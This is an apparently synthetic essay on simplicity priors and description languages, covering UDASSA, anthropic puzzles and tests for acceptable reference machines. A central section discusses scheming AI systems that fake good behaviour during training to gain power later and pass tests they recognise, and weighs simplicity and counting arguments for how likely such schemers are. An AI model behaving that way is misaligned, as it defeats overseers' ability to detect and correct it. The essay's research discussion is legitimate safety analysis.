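- If the first bit gives the result of the coin and a second bit gives the day, but only after tails, the addresses are 1, 00 and 01. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and heads has a probability of 1/2.

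Philosophers have defended both answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Supporters of UDASSA usually hope for something close to 1/3, but to get it they must assume that an extra waking doesn't require an extra bit. Carlsmith accepts that people often use rough versions of an ideal method, as when someone estimates how far a negative medical test should change their mind. But with the universal prior, he says he is guessing what the calculation would produce rather than doing a small version of it.

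He also asks why, if UDASSA is true, he is not a quark. A claw that reads the state of one particle can use terms already present in the program for physics. A claw that reads a person's experience has to locate a shifting cloud of atoms and compute what it perceives, which might require a definition of "observer". If that definition takes 100,000 bits, the record of a conveniently placed quark has about 2^100,000 times the weight of a human observer-moment. Finney similarly worried that his theory might suggest one is a table or the number 3. He responded by considering only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own.

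Finney's restriction works, but it brings back the judgement about who counts as an observer that Dai's method was supposed to make less important. A supporter could instead point out that anyone asking the question already has human experiences, so programs that print a quark's history no longer fit the data. Carlsmith concedes that rival theories also assume we are observers. Even so, if a theory's prior covers everything and assigns almost no probability to human experience, the theory predicts our experience poorly.

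The size of that failure depends on the description language. If the reference machine is a human brain, "what the woman in room A sees" is a short phrase, while reading a quark's state requires a program for physics and instructions for running it. On that machine, being a person could be far more probable than being a quark.

### Why Dai gave it up

Dai moved away from UDASSA and explained why in two 2007 posts, which he later collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The first post describes a prisoner whose mind runs on a captor's computer. The captor rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it shows 0, makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner. Every copy must then guess whether the die shows 0, and the captor will support the prisoner's family if the guess is right. All the copies run the same program, so they give the same answer.

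The ten equally likely outcomes contain 100 prisoners in total, 91 of them in the outcome where the die shows 0. If each counts equally, a prisoner should be 91 per cent sure that the die shows 0. But saying "no" supports the family in nine outcomes out of ten, so Dai would say "no". He concludes that the weight of a decision's outcomes matters and the weight of the person deciding is irrelevant.

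A commenter objected that the universal prior might not give 91 per cent. Picking out one prisoner among 91 takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the 91 together may have no more weight than one prisoner in any other outcome. The probability of 0 would then stay at one tenth. This is the second way of writing Sleeping Beauty's address, so the probability the theory gives in Dai's example depends on the format. Another commenter accepted the 91 per cent but denied that it conflicts with saying "no", because the family receives the money once per outcome, not once per copy. That seems right. The example shows that the probability of being in a place can be a bad guide to action, but it doesn't show that there is no such probability.

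Dai's second post is about the universal prior itself. He could not imagine what would justify choosing one universal machine's prior as the objective measure. The prior also gives no weight to anything a program cannot compute, such as a device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Dai saw no way to be certain that such things don't exist. Finney (2005) had already acknowledged this challenge in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. He wrote that someone who isn't certain such devices are impossible should not base a theory of all universes on a prior that gives them probability zero.

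Dai came to treat the weights as measures of how much a person cares about different outcomes, which may vary from person to person. He had already sketched the corresponding approach to decisions in the mailing-list thread *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), where a person considers what would follow if every instance of themselves made the same choice. A woman in the corridor who reasons this way sees that if both copies take the bet, they lose £3 in total. If she cares equally about both, she refuses the bet without having to decide how likely she is to be in room A.

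## Which minds neural network training favours

The odds that training will produce one kind of AI system rather than another are easier to test than the odds of being in room A, which nobody can check. People can run the training and examine the result. A neural network starts with random weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's score on a set of examples or tasks. Many settings of the weights score equally well but lead to different behaviour in new situations. Training's inductive bias is its tendency to find some of these settings rather than others, and experiments suggest that it often favours simple functions. Some AI safety researchers have argued that it favours simple goals too, and that this makes some dangerous kinds of system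 more likely.

### The argument from simple goals

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it understands the training process and performs well in order to gain power later. He put the probability of producing a schemer at about 25 per cent if people used the standard methods of the time to train goal-directed systems capable of scheming.

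Suppose the trainers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Its goal might be gold coins, as they intend, or the reward itself. It might also be to obtain as much hydrogen as possible, in which case the system would collect coins so that the trainers leave its goal alone until it can act freely. Systems with any of these goals collect the coins, much as very different reward functions fitted Anna's running, so the training score doesn't favour any of them.

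Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave as intended during training, so training could produce a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest. The intended goal is fixed and may be complicated, for example "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way". If training favours simple goals, schemers therefore have an advantage.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made this more precise by treating a system's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its procedure for pursuing goals, and its goal. Only the goal differs between the systems he compares. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the section of his report on this argument, Carlsmith doubts that the other two parts would stay the same, because a schemer also has to work out when to hide its aims, which may make the rest of the system more complex.

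### How much a simpler goal saves

The word "simple" has two meanings in this argument. Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the network's algorithm would be if it were rewritten in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity and notes that it depends on the programming language. He prefers parameter simplicity, which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. The network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for other things that raise its score in training.

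He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most one per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If the simplest schemer's goal takes one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

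Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Both systems already have the concept in their model of the world, and the honest one needs only a pointer that marks it as the goal. If there are 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), a pointer to any one of them takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

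Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage is probably very small. This follows if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, since 50 extra parameters in a trillion would hardly affect the score. But under a simplicity prior, the size of the whole network cancels out, and only the difference in length between the two systems' descriptions matters. If each extra bit halves the probability, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15.

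The strength of the argument therefore depends on how steeply training penalises each bit, which the parameter count doesn't show. A steep penalty would also apply to the reasoning a schemer needs to hide its aims. If each extra bit halved a system's probability, and that reasoning took 60 bits while the simpler goal saved 50, the schemer would be about a thousand times less likely than the honest system.

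### The network as a description language

Carlsmith illustrates how pointers might differ in length by imagining a network that stores its concepts in a numbered database. "Pleasure" takes 23 parameters to represent and is at location 15. "Wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, takes 10,000 parameters and is at location 125,355. In binary, the two locations have 4 and 17 digits, so the pointers differ by only 13 bits.

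The order of the database works like a description language. Hydrogen might have a shorter address than gold coins if small concepts come first, but a longer one if the concepts that training uses most come first. Carlsmith doubts that a system trained entirely on gold coins would maximise hydrogen merely because hydrogen was the simplest goal. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to use as goals, this also favours the intended goal. He also warns against relying on the database picture, and nobody knows what order a real network would use.

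More generally, the architecture and the training procedure together do the job of a reference machine. Random initial weights replace the coin tosses fed to U, and the probability that they make the network compute a function f defines a code length for f:

length of f in the network's language = −log₂ P(f)

An ordinary network has a fixed size and can't run arbitrary programs, so the invariance theorem doesn't limit how far the network's code lengths can differ from Python's.

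Parity, for example, is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It takes only a short sentence of English or a short line of Python to describe, but flipping any single bit changes the answer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a finding by Hahn and Rofin that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have difficulty learning functions this sensitive to their inputs. It also cites evidence that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the training data when programs are written in RASP, a language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. A program's length in RASP may therefore be a better guide to what a transformer will learn than its length in Python.

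A concept that is complex to define in code can also be simple to specify using a trained network. Defining honesty in Python might take millions of bits, but if a language model already represents honesty, a pointer to that representation is enough. For the same reason, "what she really wants" is a short description when the reference machine is a human brain.

Engineers can change this language by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that an architecture's bias towards a particular level of complexity is already visible when its weights are random. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 design whose activation functions bias networks towards complex functions. It also cites a 2026 result that transformers' bias towards simplicity is so strong that researchers can construct noisy data sets that transformers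 fail to learn from.

### Counting goals

A related argument relies on counting goals instead of measuring them. Far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to do what its trainers want, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, gives a similar example in which the goals compatible with human survival are only a tiny part of a vast space of possible goals.

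In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so the functions that fail on new problems vastly outnumber those that can add. Yet networks trained this way generalise to new problems.

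They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. These probabilities depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

Belrose and Pope also reject the argument from simple goals. A short description makes something likely only if the language gives short codes to likely things, as the names in the horse race did. "Simple" is then just another word for "likely", and we can't use our sense of which goals sound simple to predict what training will produce. This is a strong objection to judging simplicity in English or Python, but it doesn't rule out measuring a network's own code lengths.

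They add that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. But a language model must already change its answer when somebody adds the word "not" to a prompt, so this bias can't rule out sharp responses to small cues.

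Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs instead of functions. As in Hutter's argument for short programs, a program that needs fewer bits leaves more bits free to vary, so it has more versions. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits and memorising the examples takes 600, the rule has at least 2^500 times as many versions, so counting programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

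Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied this to goals. "The goal is" takes fewer bits to write than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program leaves the rest unspecified, whatever random bits follow become the goal. On this view, counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same prior. That answers the objection about arithmetic, but it also makes the counting argument depend on the description language. One commenter asked what counting still added once some possibilities had far more weight than others.

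Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it very likely that he ate Chinese food. We would learn little about where he ate from finding out that he played golf last week, even though the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, networks learning to add is evidence that training has a bias, but not that the bias favours or disfavours schemers. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about the bias should override the count.

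### What random networks compute

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how a small network's preference for simple functions balances against the number of functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, seven binary inputs and one binary output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

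No program can compute K, so they used a substitute called Lempel–Ziv complexity. It treats a function as the list of its 128 outputs and roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the list. A list of zeros scores low, and the results of 128 coin tosses usually score high.

With ordinary initial weights, the probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the two effects cancelled and the total probability was about the same at every level of complexity. More generally, if each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then

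total probability at complexity K ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, all levels of complexity are equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions with a complexity of 100 are together 256 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20, even though each individual function is far less likely. The researchers saw a similar effect when they widened the spread of the initial weights eightfold. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many of them.

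Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with ordinary weights did much better when the function to be learned was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. They also predicted which functions training would find by combining the random-weight probabilities with the fit to the data, and the results matched. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. For these networks, they used a measure of complexity based on how often small changes to an image alter the network's answer.

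These experiments are good evidence of a bias towards simple functions. But a function here is a policy, and a simple goal can require a complex policy, as winning at Go did for AlphaGo. Conversely, someone with many conflicting wishes may do nothing, which is one of the simplest policies. A bias towards simple policies could therefore favour a system with a complicated goal. A table of 128 answers also contains no separate goal whose length could be measured.

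Lempel–Ziv complexity is a kind of description language. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if we list the inputs in numerical order, but a string with no evident pattern if we list them in random order. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures give similar results for these functions. There is no agreed complexity measure for goals. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases in the training method beyond the one visible in random weights.

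### Small weights and short programs

A theorem from 2026 connects one part of training directly to Kolmogorov complexity. Most training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly after every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited memory, so that they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed unit δ. Let S(f) be the smallest possible sum of the weights' sizes, each divided by δ, in a network that computes f. Then

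S(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. In the most economical networks, S(f) is roughly the number of non-zero weights. The logarithm comes from their positions, since specifying where each weight goes takes more bits in a larger network. A function with a complexity of a billion bits needs about 33 million such weights, each carrying about 30 bits.

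Changing the reference machine changes K(f) by at most a constant, so the ratio still approaches 1. The theorem therefore holds for both Python and a machine designed to make "maximise hydrogen" a one-bit goal. We can't use it to predict which of two goals training would favour if their lengths differ by 50 bits, which is equivalent to fewer than two weights in a network of this size.

The theorem also concerns only the smallest weights that could compute the function, and training may never find them. Musat adds that the usual random distributions of weights probably don't reproduce the universal prior over functions.

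### Evidence from trained networks

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how likely random weights are to behave almost exactly like a given trained network. They start from the trained weights, move in random directions and measure how far they can go before the behaviour changes noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits with the network as the description language.

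The method is far too imprecise to detect a difference of 50 bits. A simpler version usually gives probabilities that are millions of orders of magnitude too low, and nobody knows how accurate the improved estimates are.

But it can detect large differences. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on the training images but badly on others. By the end of training, random weights were less likely to produce the poisoned network, so it had a longer description. The difference appeared even when they measured it using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

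This resembles the comparison we would need for schemers, which also behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The badly behaved network was more complex. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the experimenters had to reward that network for its mistakes, and an image classifier has no plan to hide. The researchers hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming.

Experiments can also show which goal a system seems to have learned. In a video-game study by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter raised in reply to Belrose and Pope, the intended goal was to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned the simpler goal of going right. Putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of training levels was enough to correct this. Byrnes replied that this system was far from capable of scheming, and a schemer would collect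 the coin wherever the trainers put it.

Tests can overcome even a strong prior towards scheming if schemers often fail them. But if a schemer recognises the tests and passes them as often as an honest system does, no number of passes will change the odds that a system is a schemer. Researchers would then have to look for differences in the weights, as Scherlis and Belrose did with a poisoned network.

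## Proposed tests for an acceptable description language

Anyone who applies a simplicity prior on paper has to choose a description language (a trained network's language can't be chosen after training). People have therefore looked for rules that would exclude rigged machines and keep sensible ones. Three machines from the earlier cases are good tests of such rules. The first, V, adds n bits to the description of every human-like transcript. The second, the dogmatic machine, makes an agent expect to lose everything if it ever departs from some fixed policy. The third, Habryka's human brain with a notebook, was not rigged, but "she is a witch" is a very short hypothesis on it.

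### Short translators

The definition of a universal machine is already a weak test. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) contrasts two versions of it. Kolmogorov calls a machine optimal if its descriptions are never longer than another machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff's condition is stricter: for any other machine, there must be a fixed prefix that makes this one behave like it. A machine that accepts only programs of even length, with a filler bit where necessary, can be optimal but isn't universal, because no fixed prefix gives both odd-length and even-length programs an even length. Neither definition limits the size of the constant, and V satisfies both.

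An obvious additional test, which Leike and Hutter consider, is to require that a new machine have a short interpreter on a machine everyone already accepts, such as U. If that interpreter has t bits, the new machine can't make any object more than t bits simpler than it is on U. This rules out machines built to make a particular complex object simple. For example, a machine with a one-bit program for one particular string of a million coin tosses fails the test, because its interpreter has to contain the whole string.

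Requiring the new machine to have a short interpreter on U limits how much simpler an object can become, but not how much more complex. A machine V can have a short interpreter on U and still need n + 1 bits to run U, even if n is a billion. A second rule, that U must also have a short interpreter on the new machine, excludes V when n is large. If the interpreter for the new machine has t bits and the one for U has s bits, no object can become more than t bits simpler or s bits more complex. The odds between any two objects then stay within a factor of 2^(s+t) of their odds on U.

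The limit is hard to set. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, might fill a page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. A limit high enough to admit both languages also admits a version of V with a penalty of 15,000 bits, which changes the odds by a factor more than 4,500 digits long. A much lower limit would exclude most real languages and still admit a dogmatic machine with a simple policy, since such a machine may need only ten bits to run U.

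Both rules also depend on starting from U. Leike and Hutter concede that the rules only move the choice back to the first machine. If everyone had started from V, U would fail instead, because its interpreter on V has n + 1 bits. Similarly, Python would pass the one-way rule with a 1,000-bit instruction if everyone had started from a human brain, but the brain would fail if everyone had started from Python.

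### Measuring a machine in its own language

To avoid needing a first machine, we could measure each machine's complexity in its own language and choose the simplest. But measuring the length of the shortest prefix that makes a machine emulate itself can't rank the machines, because the empty prefix always works and every machine scores zero.

We could instead measure the shortest program that prints the machine's own blueprint. But a designer can make that program as short as they like. Let W be a machine that prints W's blueprint when its input is 0, and runs V on the rest of the input when the first bit is 1. Such a machine exists because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can have access to its own text. Every other object now needs at least two bits, so W is the simplest object in its own language, but human-like transcripts still carry the full n-bit penalty.

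A variant starts with any machine, finds which machine has the shortest blueprint on it, switches to that machine and repeats. If the procedure starts at W, it stays there. It finds machines on which their own blueprint is the shortest, which is different from being neutral between machines.

### A random walk over machines

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) is the most serious attempt to avoid starting from a chosen reference machine. Its idea is that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. The machine with a one-bit program for a million coin tosses can imitate U after reading a single bit, but U needs about a million bits to imitate that machine. A process that moves from machine to machine by random imitation should therefore spend most of its time at natural ones.

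The walk works like this:

1. Start at a universal machine C and toss a coin for the first bit of its program.
2. Once C has read that bit, what remains is itself a machine, which does with any string what C does with the bit followed by that string.
3. If this new machine is universal, move to it. If it isn't, use the opposite bit, which always leads to a universal machine.
4. Repeat from the new machine.

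If each machine had a definite long-run share of the steps, those shares would be the machines' weights. The probability of a string would then be its weighted average over all machines, and nobody would have to choose a single machine.

V would do badly on this test. From V, a first bit of 0 leads to a machine that can't print human-like transcripts and so isn't universal. The walk must therefore follow the n + 1 bits of V's long prefix, which lead to U. It can return to V only if the coin flips spell out an interpreter for V.

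Averaging would also weaken the penalty even if V kept a large share. In the earlier example, U favours a transcript over its rival by about a million to one, and V, with n = 100, strongly favours the rival. Counting only shortest programs, an equal mixture of the two machines still favours the transcript by about 700,000 to 1, because V's tiny probability for the transcript hardly lowers the average. Averaging does not protect against favouritism in the same way, because one machine with a one-bit program for the rival would dominate the mixture.

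Unfortunately, the long-run shares don't exist. Müller's proof uses an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into U, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). Every machine in the chain is universal, since i zeros always lead to U. But the chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃, and so on, so the chance of never leaving is

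1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

Any universal machine can imitate M₁, so the walk can enter the chain from any machine. Each time it enters, it has a 29 per cent chance of never coming back, so eventually it never returns. It therefore visits each machine only finitely often, and every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces a slightly modified copy of itself.

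A smaller set of machines can have long-run shares. In Müller's example, the designer chooses one machine and a short reset word, and every machine in the set turns into the chosen machine whenever the word appears in its input. With a two-bit reset word, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight. The long-run shares therefore depend heavily on the designer's choice.

Müller also gives a general reason for the failure. If every machine in a set with long-run shares applies the same reversible program for renaming strings to its output, the resulting set has long-run shares too. When the program swaps a human transcript with a patternless string of the same length, the two strings exchange probabilities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument is convincing for any method that ignores what strings represent, because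 such a method can't be used to tell which string is the transcript, but it isn't a theorem about all possible attempts.

One response is to keep only the statements that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* describes this as normal practice among algorithmic information theorists, who state probabilities only up to a constant factor. This restriction still allows the prediction that a long enough run of ones will probably continue, but it rules out any comparison between two rival transcripts.

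### Summing over programs

Averaging over the programs of a single machine is a more modest idea. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that having many programs is another way of being simple. The essay replaces the length of the shortest program for a function f with

−log₂ Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that compute f.

Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one that is eight bits shorter.

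The reason to sum over programs is that some choices in a program are arbitrary. Code that draws a room has to put the origin somewhere, perhaps in a corner or at the centre, and specifying the place takes bits. If every choice works equally well, there are many programs of about that length, and adding their weights cancels the extra bits. Soares thinks that physics is full of such choices. Summing can also change which prediction is favoured. If the shortest program has 4 bits and predicts a 0, but three 5-bit programs predict a 1, then 1 has the greater total weight, 3/32 against 2/32.

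This correction is reasonable, and the universal prior has always included it, but the result still depends on the language because |p| is a length in some particular language. V's penalty is almost the same either way. The sum also gives a designer another way to build in preferences, since 1,024 twenty-bit synonyms carry as much weight as one ten-bit name. Soares later added a note accepting that the two measures differ by at most a constant, which depends on the language.

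### Cheap basic operations

Armstrong and Mindermann's c-reasonable languages suggest a test that doesn't refer to a first machine. A language is acceptable only if no operation on a chosen list of basic operations ever adds more than c bits to a description. This excludes languages that describe one object in one bit but need millions of bits for closely related objects.

V fails if "flip every bit" is on the list, because flipping a flipped transcript back adds nearly n bits. But the designer can fix this by penalising flipped transcripts too. Flipping then never moves a string from outside the penalised set into it, so it never adds the penalty, and the new machine passes. In general, a penalty of any size passes if no listed operation moves a string into the penalised set from outside.

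The original test has this gap as well, because all four of Armstrong and Mindermann's operations change the planner and the reward but leave the resulting policy alone. If a language added a billion bits to every planner–reward pair that produces Anna's policy, it would be exactly as reasonable as before, since the operations never lead into or out of this set. This does not weaken their argument, which compares only pairs with the same policy, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a person like Anna is likely to exist.

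A designer can usually get around a better list of operations by spreading the penalty out. Suppose the list includes "go to the next string in numerical order". Counting upwards from outside the penalised set eventually leads into it, and that step adds about n bits, so V fails again. The designer can then give a transcript 1,000 extra bits, the string just before it 980, the one before that 960, and so on down to zero. To impose a 980-bit penalty, for example, the machine prints the string only if the program starts with at least 980 ones. No step now adds more than 20 bits beyond what it adds on U, yet the transcripts keep their full penalty. Most of the other penalised strings differ from a transcript only in the last few bits. The same method works for any finite list, unless a few of its operations can turn every string into a transcript.

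The dogmatic machine also passes without any trick. If a machine has short translators to and from U, any operation that takes few bits to specify on U takes only slightly more on that machine, because the translators add only s + t bits. The brain passes too, since "now flip every bit of the answer" is a short instruction in English.

### Small, buildable and textbook machines

Limiting a machine to very few parts would barely limit the penalty its hidden preferences can impose, because V needs only two parts that U lacks, a test for transcripts and a counter. The number of parts also depends on what counts as a single part. If a transcript filter counted as one, V would be hardly larger than U.

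*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) uses the universe as the reference machine. It defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it, which is meant to make a separate reference machine unnecessary. The paper acknowledges difficulties with this definition, and at least two seem serious here. The definition requires knowledge of the laws of physics, which many people hoped to infer using a simplicity prior. Volumes also aren't probabilities, so someone has to choose how much extra volume halves the probability.

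Requiring only that people could build the machine excludes almost none. A short program can run V on any laptop, and human brains already exist, though not with endless notebooks.

Requiring a textbook design is stricter. No textbook would print V or the dogmatic machine as its standard example, so both fail. Rathmanner and Hutter offer some support for this approach. In their account, a universal machine only has to decode the description of another machine and then run it, so two universal machines that use the same code behave identically, and choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code. They think it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is. For instance, a plain list of a machine's states and symbols seems natural, but a code that also attaches a transcript filter to every entry does not.

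But that judgement depends on recognising the trick, and it doesn't rank the many codes that have no trick. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) notes that people who use an advanced programming language as the reference machine can usually justify its details only loosely. It also argues that the choice of machine matters even for finding simple patterns. Textbook writers wanted machines that are easy to explain and to prove theorems about, which is no evidence that those machines give a fair prior over minds. In the example of the two women in the corridor, measuring from the west and measuring from the east are equally reasonable but give opposite odds.

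### Background knowledge first

Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest putting everything already known in front of the new data, so that any universal machine can be used without harm. This largely works for predictions, but not for actions that nobody has tried or for accounts of Anna's motives that predict the same behaviour.

The record of what people know can still change the odds between those accounts, because people wrote it. It contains novels, diaries and court reports whose writers constantly explain actions by motives and excuse some actions as weakness. The theory of mind that took millions of bits in Python can therefore be specified with a short reference to the record. This makes the intended account of Anna much shorter, but only because the record already contains the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer must add. A library of Norse poetry would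 similarly shorten accounts that invoke Thor.

Background knowledge also brings in less obvious conventions. Suppose the copying experiment takes place in a corridor whose western end is on the Greenwich meridian, which a conference in Washington voted to make the prime meridian in 1884. Anyone whose background knowledge includes the world's atlases can measure from that end, so the woman in room A, 700 metres away, has a shorter address than the woman in room B. Each woman would then think she is more likely to be in room A, partly because of the conference's choice.

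Somebody also has to decide what counts as knowledge. Rathmanner and Hutter have science in mind, but a physicist and a priest might disagree about which books to include. The choice matters most for questions that no observation can settle.

### Grue and natural predicates

Goodman's "grue" applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the next one.

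Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version in arithmetic. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. Its value at 4 is 4, at 8 it is 8, and at 11 it is 11. Most people would guess that its value at 0 is 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

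also fits all three observations, and it gives 9 at 0. Altogether 19^16 functions fit, and exactly one in 19 of them gives any particular value at 0.

Whether family size counts against the odd rule depends on which family we assign it to. The rule belongs to a family of 130,321 cubic polynomials, compared with 361 straight lines for the obvious rule, but it also belongs to a family of only 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². That smaller family looks contrived to us, but someone who found such cubics natural could call the straight lines contrived with equal justification.

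Under a seventh test, therefore, a language is acceptable if its basic terms are ones that human observers naturally apply, like "green", "straight" and "person". Goodman similarly preferred "green" because people have long used it to make predictions, so it is better entrenched in their language. This describes how people choose terms, but past success can't be the ultimate justification for their choice. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that seeing the full solutions to any number of earlier problems doesn't reduce the number of possible solutions to the next one, unless one starts with some preference among them.

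The test excludes machines built around "grue", but on a strict reading it excludes nothing else of interest. V passes, because its special clause withholds anything that fits the natural human predicate "anything a person might have typed". On a looser reading, whatever people find easy to describe must have a short description. V then fails for large n, but the brain machine passes better than any other machine, and witches have short descriptions in its language. Choosing a language for its closeness to human thought mostly settles in advance whether a fair language makes human-like agents improbable.

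It is also unclear whose predicates matter when the mind isn't human. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout an AI system's training and then fails when people start using the system, safe and saferous behaviour look the same in training. "Safe" is the natural word for the trainers, but that doesn't show whether it is also the shorter description in the network's language.

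### A common machine and a personal library

Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with how accessible a description is to a particular reasoner, given everything that reasoner can already look up. In their example, someone can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the play, sending a compressed file to a reader who can unpack it, giving a command that downloads it, or writing "Text of Hamlet" for someone who knows the play. Each successive description is shorter but needs a better-equipped reader.

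Formally, everyone shares a small reference machine U, and each reasoner adds a library q that programs can consult. The resulting prior, M^q, is the probability of each output when U runs random bits with access to q. Under the proposal, people could settle on U as a "Schelling point", an option that each person picks because they expect the others to pick it. Anyone who prefers Python or another language puts an interpreter for it in their library.

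The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor. Define a predictor's loss on some data as −log₂ of the probability it gave to that data. Then

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ what the rival's code reveals about the data beyond q + a constant.

For example, a program that predicts a thousand coin tosses perfectly beats M^q by about a thousand bits, but it must already contain the results. A second theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to produce much information of this kind if the library lacks it. So no method the reasoner could realistically have used would have predicted much better.

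This improves on putting background knowledge first because it explains why a reasoner is entitled to the language they happen to have. It also handles several machines at once. If a library holds interpreters for both U and V, predictions are nearly as good as with the better machine, and the loss is only the few bits needed to select its interpreter. V's penalty then does little harm, as with Müller's averages.

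The common machine still matters. If everyone had chosen V, no library could remove the penalty, because V checks whatever it prints, including the output of interpreters from the library. Only the long prefix avoids the check. The paper requires a common machine that keeps all the constants in its theorems small, which excludes V for large n but not for small n. The paper also acknowledges that a finite library can be built into the machine. A machine with a library is then another universal machine, and M^q is the ordinary universal prior on it.

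The effect of the library also depends on whether the reasoner treats it as the beginning of the sequence to be predicted or only as a reference work. Suppose it records a million zeros, and the next bit is unknown. In the first case, the probability of a one is tiny and shrinks towards zero as the record grows. In the second, the probability never falls below some fixed amount, however long the record is. A library used only for reference therefore doesn't reduce a bias in the way that Rathmanner and Hutter's long history does.

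The theorem has two gaps when applied to minds. It limits only how badly a reasoner predicts, so two accounts of Anna's motives that make the same predictions have the same loss. It also applies only to logarithmic loss. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it fails if we instead count wrong yes-or-no predictions, and that many real situations demand a commitment to one action. The dogmatic machine does harm through such commitments. Yet with ε = 0.001 it would be acceptable as a common machine, because it adds only about ten bits to the constants for a simple policy.

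### Verdicts on the three machines

In the table, the penalty for V is a million bits, the test for human-like transcripts is short, and the dogmatic machine has ε = 0.001 and a simple policy. Python is the agreed first machine, and translators are limited to 20,000 bits.

| Test | V | Dogmatic machine | Human brain | What somebody must still choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interpreter on an agreed machine | Passes | Passes | Fails | The agreed machine and the limit |
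| Short translators both ways | Fails | Passes | Fails | The agreed machine and the limit |
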